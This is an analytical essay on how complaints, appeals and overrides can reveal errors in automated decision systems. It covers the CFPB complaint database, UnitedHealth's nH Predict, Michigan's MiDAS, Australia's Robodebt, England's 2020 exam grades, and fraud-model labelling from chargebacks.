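The most common complaints about bank accounts in 2025 concerned deposits and withdrawals. Some people said their bank had let a scammer take their money. Others couldn't access their money, sometimes because the bank suspected fraud. If a fraud model made these decisions, it may have missed the scams in the first group and raised false alarms in the second.

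Suppose a bank's customers file 300 complaints of the first kind and 100 of the second each month. After the bank makes its model stricter, they file 150 and 250. An analyst who counted all complaints about the bank's accounts together would see 400 a month before and after the change, and might conclude that the model was performing as before.

People also rarely know whether software made the decision. When credit card companies closed accounts, they typically cited business concerns such as suspicious activity. A customer given that reason can't tell whether a model or an employee flagged the account. The CFPB report has no category for automated decisions.

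In credit reporting, the most common issue was incorrect information on a report. In debt collection, complaints in which people answered "I do not know" when asked for the type of debt rose 240 percent above the monthly average for the previous two years. This suggests that many more people were disputing debts they didn't recognise, but not that matching software had become less accurate. An unfamiliar debt may come from a matching error, which is a software fault, but it may also come from identity theft, or the person may have forgotten it.

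The written accounts can separate some of these cases. Dai and colleagues cite three academic studies, published between 2013 and 2021, that found problematic trends by analysing the Bureau's complaints together. Finding model errors in the text would be harder. Searching for "algorithm" would mostly find complaints from people who already suspected one was involved. A regulator could instead sort the accounts by what happened, take a random sample of each kind, and ask the companies whether software had made the decision. Without the companies' answers, a researcher could measure how consistently the texts had been sorted, but not how often a model was responsible.

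One wrong entry can produce complaints about a lender and all three large credit-reporting companies, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's form lets a person complain about up to four companies in one submission. Publicity can also increase complaints. Complaints about bank accounts jumped in early 2025 after the Bureau announced several enforcement cases, and some of these customers may have had the same problem for months and only then learned where to complain. The Bureau also doesn't know how many decisions companies made, so it can't calculate an error rate from complaints.

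### Who files

In 2025, Georgia residents filed the most complaints per person of any state, about 48 per 1,000 residents, and Vermont residents filed the fewest, about 2 per 1,000. These rates use 2020 census populations.

The gap in complaint rates between Georgia and Vermont depends heavily on the product. Georgia had about 29 times as many complaints per resident about credit reporting, but only about 2.6 times as many about mortgages. A greater readiness to complain about everything can't alone explain this difference, because it should make the two ratios similar. Georgians may have more errors in their credit files or more debts that appear there, or firms that file complaints for customers may be more active in the state.

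Some of the recorded locations may also be wrong. The Bureau's table lists 2,947 complaints about money transfers and virtual currencies from the US Virgin Islands, which have fewer than 100,000 residents, but only 2,626 from New Jersey, which has more than 9 million. Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026) reports that the Bureau plans to validate addresses when people submit complaints.

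People gave their age in only 10 percent of complaints, and 2.1 percent of complaints came from people who said they were service members, veterans or members of their families. The annual report doesn't break complaints down by race or income. The sequential test for over-represented groups requires each reporter's group, so even a comparison by age would depend on guessing ages for the other 90 percent of complaints. State totals are also too coarse to show whether residents of poorer neighbourhoods complain less about the same errors.

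### Bulk complaints about credit reports

The Bureau received about 352,000 complaints in 2019, 1.7 million in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. In the year to June 2026 it received about 8.3 million, according to Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*. Nearly all of the growth up to 2025 came from complaints about credit reporting.

The Bureau partly blames third parties, including social media personalities who give credit advice and credit repair organisations, which people hire to improve their credit records. It says large language models and AI agents have made it easier to flood the system with repetitive or false complaints. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, makes a similar case in *CFPB Changes Consumer Complaint System* (2026), which describes efforts to stop people from using complaints to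 remove accurate but unfavourable information.

People with accurate records of missed payments have a plausible motive to complain. Credit-reporting companies generally treated a complaint about inaccurate information as a formal dispute, and a successful dispute can remove a debt from someone's report. People reporting real errors also benefit, because a complaint forces the company to look at their case. The Federal Trade Commission, which does not resolve individual complaints, has seen no similar surge, according to Mondaq. This fits the view that the prospect of a remedy attracts many of the extra complaints, but it can't show how many of them are false.

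Besides fraud, the Bureau's list of causes includes more new users, more returning users, and more complaints per session. Third parties can also file valid complaints with a person's permission.

Companies returned about 470,000 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud by the consumer, and another 63,000 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Even if there had been no such complaints in 2024, these returns would explain less than a sixth of the increase between the two years. Companies may have missed many others, so the true share is unknown.

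One nationwide credit-reporting company accounted for more than 90 percent of the suspected-fraud returns, or at least 420,000, while all the others combined accounted for fewer than 50,000. It may have received far more fraudulent complaints than its competitors or applied a looser definition of fraud.

The Bureau doesn't publish complaints that companies return for suspected fraud, litigation or unauthorised third parties. These exclusions help explain why Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* found nearly five million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in the public database for 2025, while the annual report counts 5.8 million. Complaints that companies return as duplicates, about 302,000 in 2025, are left out of both the public database and the annual totals. An analyst who compared companies using only the public data could mistake a company's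 readiness to label complaints as fraud for a low rate of errors.

### New requirements for filing

In February 2026 the Bureau added three pages of warnings that people must click through before they can complain. People must first dispute a wrong entry with the credit-reporting company, and the Bureau may not process a complaint if that dispute is still pending or less than 45 days old. They must also attest that they have done so and that their information is true.

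Further changes in June required two-factor authentication, using both an email address and a mobile phone number, and proof of relationship from anyone filing on another person's behalf. The trade group for the three large credit-reporting companies had asked for two-factor authentication and a limit on complaints per phone number, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. American Banker's *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* reported that consumer advocates warned the changes would make it harder for ordinary people to get help.

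Both effects are likely. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 complaints are bulk submissions and 400 come from people affected by real errors. New requirements stop 90 percent of the bulk submissions and 25 percent of the others, which leaves 60 and 300. Total complaints fall by 64 percent although companies make as many errors as before. The remaining complaints are better evidence, because 83 percent concern real errors, up from 40 percent, but the database no longer includes 100 people affected by real errors.

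Many people might drop out at the first step. In the Federal Trade Commission's follow-up study of credit reports, half of the people who still believed an entry was wrong after an unsuccessful dispute planned to give up. But 88 percent of those who complained about credit reporting in 2025 said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company. If that is true, the new rule adds only a wait for most of them. The Bureau notes that companies report different rates of earlier contact, so the real figure may be lower.

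The requirements could also distort comparisons between groups. Someone without a mobile phone, or an elderly person whose neighbour fills in the form, now faces an extra obstacle whether or not the complaint is justified. The Bureau could measure this by inviting a random sample of people who abandoned the form to complete it by telephone, then checking how many had found real errors.

### Public access in late 2026

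On 14 August 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stopped publishing people's written accounts and its charts of complaint data. It argued that the accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that publishing them harmed companies' reputations. AFSA, a lenders' group, agreed in *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026), calling a complaint "a claim, not a finding". In the National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, Diane Thompson of the advocacy group accused the CFPB of concealing companies' wrongdoing.

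Complaints are unrepresentative, as the Bureau says, but removing their text doesn't make the remaining figures more representative, because they come from the same people. It mainly takes away details that could help outsiders tell a frozen account from a theft, or a mixed-up credit file from a forgotten debt.

Researchers could read only the accounts that people had agreed to publish, which covered about 3.8 million of the 17 million complaints in August. The Mondaq article, written from decades of work with complaints, describes only a fraction of such accounts as useful for finding the root of a problem and favours better training for the staff who categorise them. Better categories would help, but staff can't record a type of fault that nobody has yet identified.

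Accounts published before the change remain available in the Bureau's online reading room for public records. The Bureau continues to collect new accounts and share complaint information with other agencies, so regulators can still analyse them.

The Bureau has also cut back on the enforcement and supervision that could use this information. It started only one public enforcement action in the year to June 2026 and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. Money Talks News reported that it also closed 1,327 of its 1,552 open supervisory actions against companies and cut its scheduled examinations roughly in half. Examinations matter because examiners, unlike complainants, can ask to see how a company's software reached a decision.

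The Bureau also removed from its website 35 supervisory reports containing results of earlier examinations, according to American Banker's *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*. Researchers could have compared such reports with complaints to see whether people had objected to faults that examiners later found.

### Reports designed to be analysed together

Dai and colleagues propose a different arrangement called aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences with one particular AI system, an administrator analyses the reports together as they arrive, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator must therefore decide in advance which system the reports are about, who can submit them, and which patterns are serious enough to act on.

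They contrast this with the CFPB's system, in which each company mainly answers individual complaints. The American vaccine database exists to find side effects that occur unusually often. The table compares these systems with two of their examples for AI. The loan example is hypothetical, but a hospital system has collected feedback on the medical scribe, a product that writes notes on consultations.

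| Reporting system | Subject of a report | People who could report | Possible response to a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB complaints | A named company | Its customers and others it affects | The Bureau may use it to set priorities |
| Vaccine database | A particular vaccine | Patients who received it, and health professionals | Research into a suspected side effect, public warnings |
| Loan algorithm | One bank's lending model | Everyone who applied for a loan | Gathering evidence for a discrimination case |
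| AI medical scribe | One product | Health workers who use it | Feedback to the developer, new guidance for users |

Reports about the scribe might show, for example, that it tends to make mistakes when patients must take a drug on a schedule. A developer can test for that fault, but learns much less from a complaint that a company "got my notes wrong."

Dai and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, findings from the CFPB database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. This is weak evidence that the complaints went unused, because an agency may not disclose what prompted an investigation. The CFPB says it analyses the complaint texts and uses complaint information to monitor risks and set priorities.

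Journalists have also used complaint databases. Complaints helped two reporters find a tribal lending business in Wisconsin that charged very high interest rates, as one of them describes in ProPublica's *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*. A few months after they reported on it, the tribe settled a lawsuit by Minnesota's attorney general and agreed to stop lending to Minnesotans. Borrowers could see for themselves that the loans were expensive, but faults in a lending model would be much harder to recognise from individual complaints.

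Existing databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap because they mostly collect news events involving many different systems. One entry, for example, concerns New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, but it gives little indication of how often the software misidentified anyone.

Two projects came closer by collecting data about a single kind of system. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used a Mozilla browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The study found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers, and Dai and colleagues credit it with helping drivers organise and influencing legislation. Volunteers may differ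 from other users, but both projects had a defined system and a specific question, which most complaint databases lack.

A company that runs its own reporting system can compare reports with its logs and correct the model, but it can also ignore the reports. An outside body running the system can't change the model, but it can apply legal or public pressure. Either could check a random sample of reports to estimate how many are mistaken, which would also help with bulk submissions.

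The credit-reporting surge suggests another design choice, which is whether to offer a personal remedy to people who report errors. If a report can get a debt removed, more people have a reason to report, including people whose debts are real. Without a remedy, people with real debts have less reason to report, but people with real errors may not bother either. An administrator could handle requests for a remedy separately and measure errors by surveying a random sample of users.

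### Complaints about a Dutch welfare tool

Information that could reveal a pattern may also remain scattered within one organisation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules written from the law and doesn't learn from data. The study drew on official documents and on interviews and workshops with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations.

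The city sends each complaint to the relevant department, which passes it to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city did not track error rates in its assessment of the tool's effects on fundamental rights. When asked how it measured errors, the city said they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

de Troya and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that staff handle complaints one at a time and never analyse them together, in which case nobody would ask the developer to correct a recurring fault. They did not establish that this had happened. The developer may also have tested the tool more thoroughly than the city's document suggests.

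One participant from the ombudsman's office pointed out that the tool's checks against government records could fail because the data was out of date. Suppose this led to 30 wrongful refusals in a year, and 30 caseworkers each received one complaint. Each could correct the case and reasonably regard it as an isolated mistake. If they all entered the rule and the outdated record in a shared list, someone at the city could see that the 30 complaints had the same cause and look for other people who had received the same refusal but hadn't complained.

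## Cases in which the signals were ignored or turned into targets

In the Dutch city, complaints may have stayed with individual caseworkers because nobody had arranged to collect them. In the four cases below, the people in charge had stronger signals but discounted them, settled them one at a time or, according to press reports, penalised the staff who produced them. One of the systems is a statistical model that predicts how long patients need care. The others were a fraud-detection program, a simple income-averaging rule and a formula for exam grades.

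### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs who are suing UnitedHealth over it describe how it works in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million other patients, then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed it, and UnitedHealth began using it in July 2019.

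A case manager who thinks a patient needs more days than the algorithm predicts can override the prediction by recommending a longer stay. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the news site STAT, found that naviHealth discouraged this. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' summary of their series, naviHealth told case managers to keep rehabilitation stays in nursing homes within 3 percent of the predicted length, and later within 1 percent. Even when staff argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The series' Online Journalism Awards entry, *Denied by AI*, adds that employees who did not stay close to the predictions risked losing their jobs.

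UnitedHealth told the reporters that the algorithm was only a guide. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the plaintiffs' allegations about the target and about disciplining staff. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company also said, "Coverage decisions are only made by medical directors – not by AI".

### Why such a target destroys overrides as evidence

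If the reports are right, the target largely fixed the override rate in advance. Suppose a model predicts a 15-day stay for each of 1,000 patients, 15,000 days in total, and some of these predictions are ten days too short. A 1 percent target lets staff add 150 days, enough to correct the predictions for 15 patients. The table uses invented numbers to show how many predictions staff would override. It assumes that they give all the extra days to patients who need them, and that without a target they would catch 80 percent of the errors.

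| | 100 predictions too short | 300 predictions too short |
|---|---|---|
| No target | 80 overrides | 240 overrides |
| Stays within 3 percent | 45 overrides | 45 overrides |
| Stays within 1 percent | 15 overrides | 15 overrides |

Without a target, three times as many errors produce three times as many overrides. Under the 1 percent target, overrides stay at 15, while the number of patients whose coverage ends too early rises from 85 to 285. Tightening the target from 3 to 1 percent also cuts overrides by two thirds with no change in the model, and a manager could mistake the drop for an improvement.

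Staff could extend more stays by shortening others. To give one patient ten extra days, they could discharge ten others a day early, but the log would then contain ten overrides of predictions that may have been right. If the target applied to each patient separately, staff could hardly override any predictions, since 1 percent of a 15-day stay is less than four hours.

A target also undermines the other obvious check, comparing predicted stays with actual ones. When 100 predictions are too short, the patients in the example need 16 days on average, but their covered stays average 15.15 days because coverage usually ends on the predicted date. An analyst would conclude that the model's average prediction was accurate to within 1 percent.

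Once staff can't override the model freely, the errors they would have caught have to be found through appeals, which come later and require much more effort from the patient. In this case, staff also took their objections to reporters, and the reported target became public through staff accounts and internal documents.

### The claim of a 90 percent error rate

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knew its model had a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that this figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs make the claim about reversals "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove.

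The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a KFF brief on Marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance from Medicare Advantage. KFF and HHS OIG found that people appeal Medicare Advantage denials far more often, but neither organisation's figures cover decisions to end a stay that has already begun, which are central to the complaint.

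Even if the plaintiffs' two figures were right, we could learn almost nothing from them about the model's accuracy. If patients appeal 0.2 percent of denials and win 90 percent of those appeals, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. An error rate for the model would also have to account for the predictions that did not lead to a denial.

UnitedHealth disputes that its own prior authorization denials are reversed on appeal more than 80 percent of the time. It could be right even though HHS OIG found a 97 percent reversal rate for naviHealth's nursing-facility denials, because OIG examined one service in one month and naviHealth also works for other insurers.

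The case of Gene Lokken, the first named plaintiff, shows how an error could be missing from appeal statistics. Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth confirms that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover the later care. If the denial was wrong, anyone using the reversal rate to measure errors would still count it as correct.

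The plaintiffs also allege that a successful appeal often brought only a short reprieve, because the company immediately asked for updated medical records and began the process again. UnitedHealth denies this too. If it happened, a single patient could account for several denials and reversals, and the totals would overstate how many people had appealed.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

No court has decided whether nH Predict was inaccurate or whether it made coverage decisions. A judge dismissed most of the legal claims because federal law overrode them, but let two contract claims continue. Those two depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026).

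The March order could produce better evidence about overrides. The court told UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care after a hospital stay. Those documents could show whether staff departed from predictions less often after a target was introduced. The court also ordered the company to produce its internal AI review board's documents about nH Predict, but not the model's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may be unable to test the predictions directly.

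The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong. It also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the contractor, because UnitedHealth began using them together. UnitedHealth also gave the court evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole deny these two kinds of care most often, so high denial rates there can't be attributed to this model.

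The case was still at an early stage in September. UnitedHealth noted in its answer of 4 September that the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not certified a class, so the eight named plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of everyone affected. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 14 September for the plaintiffs' expert evidence for certification. In August the two sides were also arguing over a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs explain in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that one of their measures of damages is how much members overpaid for their insurance. So even if they win, the case might not produce an estimate of how often the model was wrong.

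### MiDAS and unemployment fraud in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually rechecked its software's decisions. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. When the two disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who didn't answer within about ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any staff member looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

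Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many did not know about the finding against them. The agency put questionnaires and notices in online accounts that people no longer checked after they stopped claiming benefits, and it sent some letters to old addresses. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, long after the deadline.

MiDAS treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as grounds for a finding of fraud, which went further than an insurer would by reading a patient's silence as agreement with a denial. The people least likely to have received the questionnaire were therefore especially likely to receive an adverse decision and unlikely to appeal it.

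Claimants and their lawyers sued in federal court in 2015, and federal officials pressed the state to check its findings. That year the agency stopped issuing fraud findings by software alone and began reviewing the old ones. It reversed 93 percent of a first batch of 22,427 automated findings, and announced fuller results in 2017.

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
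|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

These percentages are much closer to error rates than an appeals office's reversal rate is, because the agency did not wait for people to appeal. They still cover only findings of fraud, so they don't measure how much fraud the software missed. A person cleared of fraud might also have been overpaid because of an honest mistake. The lower figure in the second row doesn't prove that staff prevented half of the errors, since the cases that reached them may have been different to begin with.

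### Robodebt and the tribunal decisions nobody contested

From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which used fixed rules rather than a learned model, compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. If a person didn't supply details for each fortnight, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt from the result.

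Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she correctly claimed benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. To disprove the debt, she might need payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had closed.

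Some recipients appealed their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income did not prove that a debt existed. Other decisions against the method followed. The department could have challenged them at the tribunal's higher level and then in the Federal Court, but it did not, and it continued to use averaging for other people.

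Decisions at the tribunal's first level weren't published and applied only to the person who had appealed, so each defeat cost the department one debt. By not contesting these decisions, the department avoided a higher court ruling that would have bound it in every similar case. A log of outcomes would have shown a small number of corrected cases among hundreds of thousands of debts.

When a patient wins an appeal over a predicted length of stay, the result may reflect something peculiar to that patient. Carney's reasoning, however, applied to every debt that rested on averaging alone, so one carefully argued decision was a reason to stop and check the whole scheme, whatever the reversal rate. Officials had even less excuse for treating the decision as an isolated loss because government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

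The courts came close to a ruling twice in 2019. Madeleine Masterton sued in February, and the government then reduced her debt to zero, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato brought a second case, and in November the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis, a few days after it had stopped relying on averaging alone. In 2020 it agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 on how officials had handled the warnings.

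### England's 2020 exam grades

Objections to England's 2020 exam grades succeeded within four days. The pandemic had closed schools, so pupils took no exams that summer. Instead, teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then used a formula based mainly on each school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment to decide how many of each grade the school should get, and assigned those grades to pupils in rank order.

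Pupils received their A-level grades, which decide university places, on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1 percent of teachers' grades and raised 2.2 percent. Schools could immediately compare the two sets of grades, and Ofqual published the national figures the same day. Pupils protested in the streets, and some lost university offers that week. On 15 August Ofqual issued guidance on using mock exam results in appeals, but withdrew it within hours. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades.

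Pupils could see that the formula's grade differed from their teacher's, but this didn't prove an error, because nobody knows what they would have scored in an exam. Teachers as a group had been generous, and after the change the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Some pupils whose grades the formula had lowered would probably have received the lower grade in a normal year.

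Some people did object to grades that were too high, but mainly to other people's. The formula gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes, which are more common in private schools, and critics objected that those pupils had escaped the downgrading. Pupils whose own grades were too high had no reason to object, and the remedy didn't lower those grades, because everyone kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. The remedy suddenly left universities with far more qualified applicants than they had planned for, and some asked students to wait a year.

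### What made objections effective

The table compares the four cases. The entries for nH Predict partly rest on allegations that UnitedHealth denies.

| Case | What people could see | What objecting required | Where the results came together | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | The end of coverage, but allegedly not the prediction behind it | An appeal by a sick patient or the family | The insurer's records, then a lawsuit | UnitedHealth |
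| MiDAS | Often nothing until the state took money | An appeal within 30 days of a notice that many missed | The agency's own review, after about two years of automated findings | The state agency |
| Robodebt | A debt, often with no clear explanation of the averaging | Old payslips or bank records, then a tribunal hearing | Unpublished decisions in the department's hands, later court cases | The department and ministers |
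| 2020 grades | A grade, and soon the teacher's grade as well | A protest or a call from the school | Schools, newspapers and Ofqual's figures, on the first day | Ministers and Ofqual |

In all four cases the organisation running the system had enough information to look for a pattern. The exam grades were the only case in which outsiders had it too. A head teacher could see an entire year group's results in one list, whereas UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had helped decide when to end patients' coverage. UnitedHealth acknowledges that the outside organisations that review those decisions can restore an individual patient's benefits, but the plaintiffs argue that no patient can use these reviews to challenge the process itself.

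People who could correct individual cases often had no power to change the system. Carney could cancel a debt but could not stop the averaging, and a naviHealth case manager could only argue for an extra week for a particular patient. In England, pupils' objections quickly reached ministers, who could change every grade at once and had to act before universities filled their places. A hospital or agency could get some of the same effect by sending every reversal, with its reasons, to someone with the power to suspend the model.

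### The limits of selected cases

These cases became well known because they ended in lawsuits, inquiries or a public retreat. They can't show how often organisations ignore good signals, because nobody has counted the systems that staff corrected quietly after a few complaints. They also leave out systems that drew many objections but turned out to be accurate. A high reversal rate was a sign of real errors in Michigan, but it is not necessarily one elsewhere.

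These cases also can't show which difference mattered most. The exam grades had the most visible results, and objections to them were the easiest to make, were aggregated fastest and reached ministers most directly, so any of these differences could explain the quick withdrawal. Politics may explain part of it too, since Scotland had withdrawn its own adjusted grades the week before. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to choose systems without knowing how they ended, such as every automated benefit system a country introduced in one decade, and compare what happened to the objections in each.

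## Retraining models on disputes, overrides and appeal outcomes

England's government abandoned the formula because of objections to the 2020 grades. An organisation can instead keep its model and retrain it, using successful objections as corrected answers. Payment companies have long done this, because a customer's dispute is often the only evidence that a payment was fraudulent.

### From a payment to a fraud label

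When a cardholder disputes a payment that a thief made, her bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank. This reversal, called a chargeback, becomes a "fraud" label in the training data. Payments that nobody disputes within a set time are labeled "genuine".

*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long chargebacks took to arrive for payments made through Ant International in April and May 2026. Of the chargebacks that had arrived by late October, 64 percent came within 30 days of the payment, 85 percent within 60, 94 percent within 90 and 99 percent within 120. Card networks usually give cardholders about 120 days to dispute a fraudulent payment, so the deadline may partly explain why so few came later.

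If a company with these delays labelled undisputed payments as genuine after 30 days, its training data would mislabel more than a third of the payments that customers eventually charge back. Waiting 120 days would avoid nearly all of these mistakes, but the training data would then include no fraud from the last four months.

A company can estimate the final number of chargebacks from the early ones. If 64 percent usually arrive within 30 days and 640 have arrived by then, it can expect about 1,000 in total. Solozobov warns that this works only while customers keep reporting fraud at the same speed. If a new phone app led them to report 80 percent of fraud within 30 days, the company would receive 800 early chargebacks from the same 1,000 frauds and estimate a total of 1,250. Early chargebacks may also come from fraud that is easy to notice, which would make them unrepresentative of the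 rest.

Some chargebacks are wrong. In first-party misuse, or friendly fraud, a cardholder disputes a payment she made herself. She may want to keep the goods without paying, or she may not recognise the merchant's name on her statement. These payments come from her usual phone and the goods go to her usual address, so a model trained to treat the payments as fraud may start to decline ordinary purchases. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) notes this problem and the opposite one, that cardholders never notice some fraud.

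Under a Visa rule introduced in 2023, a merchant can contest a false claim by showing that two earlier, undisputed payments with the same card match the contested one on details such as the device. The lack of earlier disputes is reasonable evidence here, because a cardholder whose card had been stolen months ago would probably have complained by now.

### Payments that were wrongly declined

A wrongly declined payment produces no chargeback because no money has moved, so the training data either omits the payment or records it as fraud that the model stopped.

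*Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) describes the same problem in recommender systems. A system that shows people only items it expects them to like can learn that they dislike some of those items, but not that they would have liked an item it never showed. Similarly, a fraud model can be corrected when it approves a fraudulent payment but not when it declines a genuine one.

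One solution is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model would decline. Suppose a bank declines 10,000 payments a month and approves another 100, chosen at random, that it would normally have declined. If customers charge back 30 of those 100 over the next four months, about 70 percent of the bank's declines were probably wrong, give or take 9 percentage points. The test lets through 30 frauds a month that the bank would otherwise have stopped. The 70 percent figure may also be too high, because the bank will count any fraud the cardholder doesn't notice as a genuine payment.

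### Investigators' labels and customers' labels

As well as relying on customers, banks employ investigators who phone the holders of suspicious cards and ask whether they made the payments. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, a 2017 paper by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, studied how to combine the two kinds of label, using more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, of which about 0.2 percent were fraudulent.

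In the experiments, investigators checked the 100 cards that the model scored as riskiest each day. Their labels were up to date but covered only cards that the model had already flagged. Labels based on whether customers disputed a payment covered every payment but came later. If the bank put both kinds in one training set, the customers' labels would vastly outnumber the investigators'.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on each kind of label and averaged the two estimated probabilities of fraud. The combination found more fraudulent cards among the 100 it flagged than a single model trained on all the labels. The researchers also joined data from two non-consecutive months to imitate a sudden shift in behaviour. The share of flagged cards that were fraudulent then fell by 7.7 percent for the combination and by 12.5 percent for the model trained only on the delayed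 labels.

The model trained only on investigators' labels was good at picking the riskiest cards but by far the worst of those tested at ranking all payments. Its training data included few ordinary purchases, so it had little basis for distinguishing slightly unusual purchases from normal ones. A bank could use such a model to choose which cardholders to call but should not use it to set the score threshold for declining payments.

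The experiments assumed that customers' labels were complete after 7 or 15 days. At Ant International, more than a third of chargebacks took over 30 days, so a real system might have had to wait longer or accept more mislabelled fraud.

### Training with fewer fraud labels

Han and colleagues reduced the need for chargebacks as training labels by first training a model on 24.5 million payment histories without fraud labels. The model saw the oldest 60 percent of the payments in each history and had to identify which of several summaries described what the customer did next. The other summaries came from customers with similar activity. To do this well, the model had to learn habits such as changing cards after a decline. The researchers then trained it on labelled fraud.

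For a digital-wallet business, this second stage used only 76 labelled frauds. The 0.5 percent of payments that the resulting model ranked as riskiest contained 28 percent of the recorded fraud. For a model of the same design without the first stage, the figure was 10 percent, even though it used all 732 labelled frauds. The saving in labels is smaller than it looks, because both models also used a separate set containing 807 frauds to choose their settings.

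The company reports that, in live use, the value of chargebacks as a share of payments was 37.7 percent lower than with its previous system. Both systems could intervene in the same share of payments, so if the new one stopped more fraud, it must also have disturbed fewer genuine customers. For small and medium-sized merchants, the estimated reduction was 28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 11 to 42 percent. These are the company's own figures, and they exclude unreported fraud.

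### When relabelling adds more errors than it removes

Other organisations can treat overrides and reversals as labels in the same way. For example, a hospital retraining a model that recommends one of two actions could record the action staff chose in each case as the right answer, whether they followed the model or overrode it.

If the hospital had simply assumed that every recommendation was right, a share e of the labels would be wrong, where e is the model's error rate. Using overrides corrects a share s·e of the labels, where s is the detection rate, but spoils a share f·(1 − e), where f is the false override rate. The labels improve only if

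s·e > f·(1 − e)

In other words, more than half of the overrides must be justified. The table applies this test to four cases from earlier sections. Two of the cases are the invented hospitals with the same override rate, one uses the rough rates for physicians who consulted ChatGPT, and one uses the estimates for Medicare Advantage denials in 2019. Each row covers 1,000 decisions.

| Case | Wrong labels without the signal | Labels corrected | Labels spoiled | Wrong labels with the signal |
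|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Hospital B | 200 | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| Physicians advised by ChatGPT | 50 | 31 | 90 | 109 |
| Medicare Advantage reversals | 133 | 28 | 32 | 137 |

Overrides would improve the training data only at Hospital B, where the model was worst. At Hospital A they would increase the number of wrong labels by 40 percent, even though the staff there caught twice the share of errors. The insurance figures are too uncertain to show whether reversals would help or harm.

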